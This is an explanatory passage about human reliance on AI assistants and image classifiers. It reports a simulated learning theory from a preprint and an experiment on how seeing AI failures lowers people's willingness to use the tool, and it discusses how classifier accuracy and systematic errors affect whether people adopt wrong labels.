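Trattner simulated people who judged 24 practice claims over three weekly sessions and took a test without the assistant 90 days later. The table gives the average share of claims they checked and the median gain in test accuracy across 1,000 sets of assumed values.

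| Assistant and task | Claims checked | Gain in unaided accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, and answers can be copied | 16% | Baseline |
| Said to make errors but never does, and answers can be copied | 40% | 2.4 points |
| Makes errors at the stated rate, and answers can be copied | 57% | 3.6 points |
| Always right, but the task requires a check | 100% | 5.8 points |

These figures follow from the theory's assumptions. Trattner collected no data from people, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed. If people learned as much from reading an explanation as from making a check, the gains would disappear. Trattner also describes a rival theory, in which doubt makes people check more thoroughly as well as more often. The two theories' predictions are nearly the same, and he estimates that a useful test to distinguish them would need about 530 people per condition.

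The theory explains little about whether people adopt a classifier's errors. It covers practice with correct feedback, and Trattner excludes everyday work in which an assistant's errors go unnoticed. It also doesn't cover the tissue experiments, which gave people no feedback while they worked with the AI. More fundamentally, all learning in the model moves people towards the right answer, so it can describe a volunteer who never learns to tell spiders from crabs, but not one who learns from the classifier that beach spiders are crabs.

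The theory also leaves out how people recognise which rule applies to an unfamiliar case. Someone sorting photographs may spend most of their effort finding the feature that matters. Trattner expects the theory to extend to clinical decisions, among other tasks, but says this still needs testing.

One suggestion is to give people tasks that they can't complete by copying the classifier's answer. For example, a wildlife project could ask volunteers to mark each of the animal's legs before choosing a species. It is not known whether this would make people less likely to adopt a classifier's errors.

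### What a more accurate classifier would change

A more accurate classifier gives people fewer wrong answers to follow, although they may be more likely to follow each one. Suppose a classifier's error rate falls from 10% to 1% of images, while the share of its errors that people accept rises from 35% to 70%. People would then follow a wrong answer on 0.7% of images, down from 3.5%.

People seem to rely more on a tool when they have seen it make fewer mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid to use the AI on tasks that paid 50 cents for success, and their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively. Bids did not differ significantly between people who saw it fail on simple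 diagrams and those who saw it fail on complex ones, so people may not be much more cautious with a tool that fails on easy tasks. The experiment did not involve a classifier, and it had no phase in which participants worked without the AI.

Higher accuracy gives people fewer chances to adopt errors, but the reduction is smaller if the remaining errors are systematic. A classifier might be right on 99% of images but always mislabel the other 1%, which are all of one kind. Someone who sorts 1,000 images would see ten wrong labels on that kind, as many as the AI gave in Vicente and Matute's warning experiments, but among 990 correct labels instead of 50. The errors might be too rare to leave an impression, or the classifier's good record might make them more convincing. No experiment has varied the proportion of wrong labels while holding their number constant.

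Developers could also reduce a systematic error directly, for example by adding pictures of spiders on beaches to the training data. If this worked, new users wouldn't encounter the error, but people who had already adopted it might keep making it until someone corrected them. Adversarial training is less relevant because it mainly prevents errors that people can rarely learn.
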